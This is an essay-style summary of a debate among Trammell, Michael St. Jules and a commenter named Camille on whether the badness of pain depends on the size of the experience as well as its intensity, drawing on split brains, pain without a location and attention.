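Trammell finds it suspicious that cutting some of a brain's connections could nearly double the suffering in it. On a view like Fischer's, the total would keep rising as we divided the brain into the brains of smaller and smaller animals, then fall to nothing once only loose neurons were left. Trammell thinks it more natural that the capacity for suffering grows more than proportionally with the number of neurons. But a capacity can rise and then fall without contradiction, just as cutting up a large sheet of paper gives us more pages to write on until the pieces are too small for a word.

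Michael St. Jules replied that pain has several components, and only some of them are spread out like a visual field. The sensation of pain has a location, but he thinks its unpleasantness probably doesn't, though he considers the question unsettled. Physical pain, sympathy for another person's pain and the pain of rejection seem to share some brain structures, and rejection doesn't hurt in any particular part of the body. Unpleasantness without a location could still make a person protect a burned hand, because the pain draws attention to the hand.

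This objection affects the whole proposal, because suffering consists of the unpleasantness and not the sensation. If a brain produces a single overall unpleasantness, a second aching arm makes that one feeling more intense, and we need no separate measure of size. Trammell answers that experience makes it hard to deny that some pains feel bad in a particular place. But someone who says "it hurts here" might be reporting the location of a sensation that feels bad to the person as a whole.

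St. Jules is more sympathetic to the related idea that a feeling matters in proportion to how much attention it takes up. Trammell compares attention to a spotlight that covers only part of a person's experience. Once pain fills the spotlight, adding more pain outside it would make little difference. Trammell thinks this is possible, but would be far from indifferent to putting one last arm into an ice bath with the rest of the body already in it.

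Another commenter, Camille, objected that people who lack a sense often experience the others more intensely, and reported caring slightly more about a deafblind person's experience because that person has a finer sense of touch. Trammell agrees that the brain may adapt, and that deaf people could even have a greater capacity for welfare overall. For this reason, Trammell's example of a smaller field is someone who has only just lost an arm and has no phantom sensations. Inferring the size of an experience from the number of senses or limbs is therefore risky.

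Pain ratings probably couldn't settle whether size is separate from intensity. A person with both hands in ice water might well rate the overall unpleasantness higher than with only one, but both views predict that. Trammell would say that the same unpleasantness now fills more of the person's experience, and St. Jules could say that a single unpleasant feeling has become stronger.
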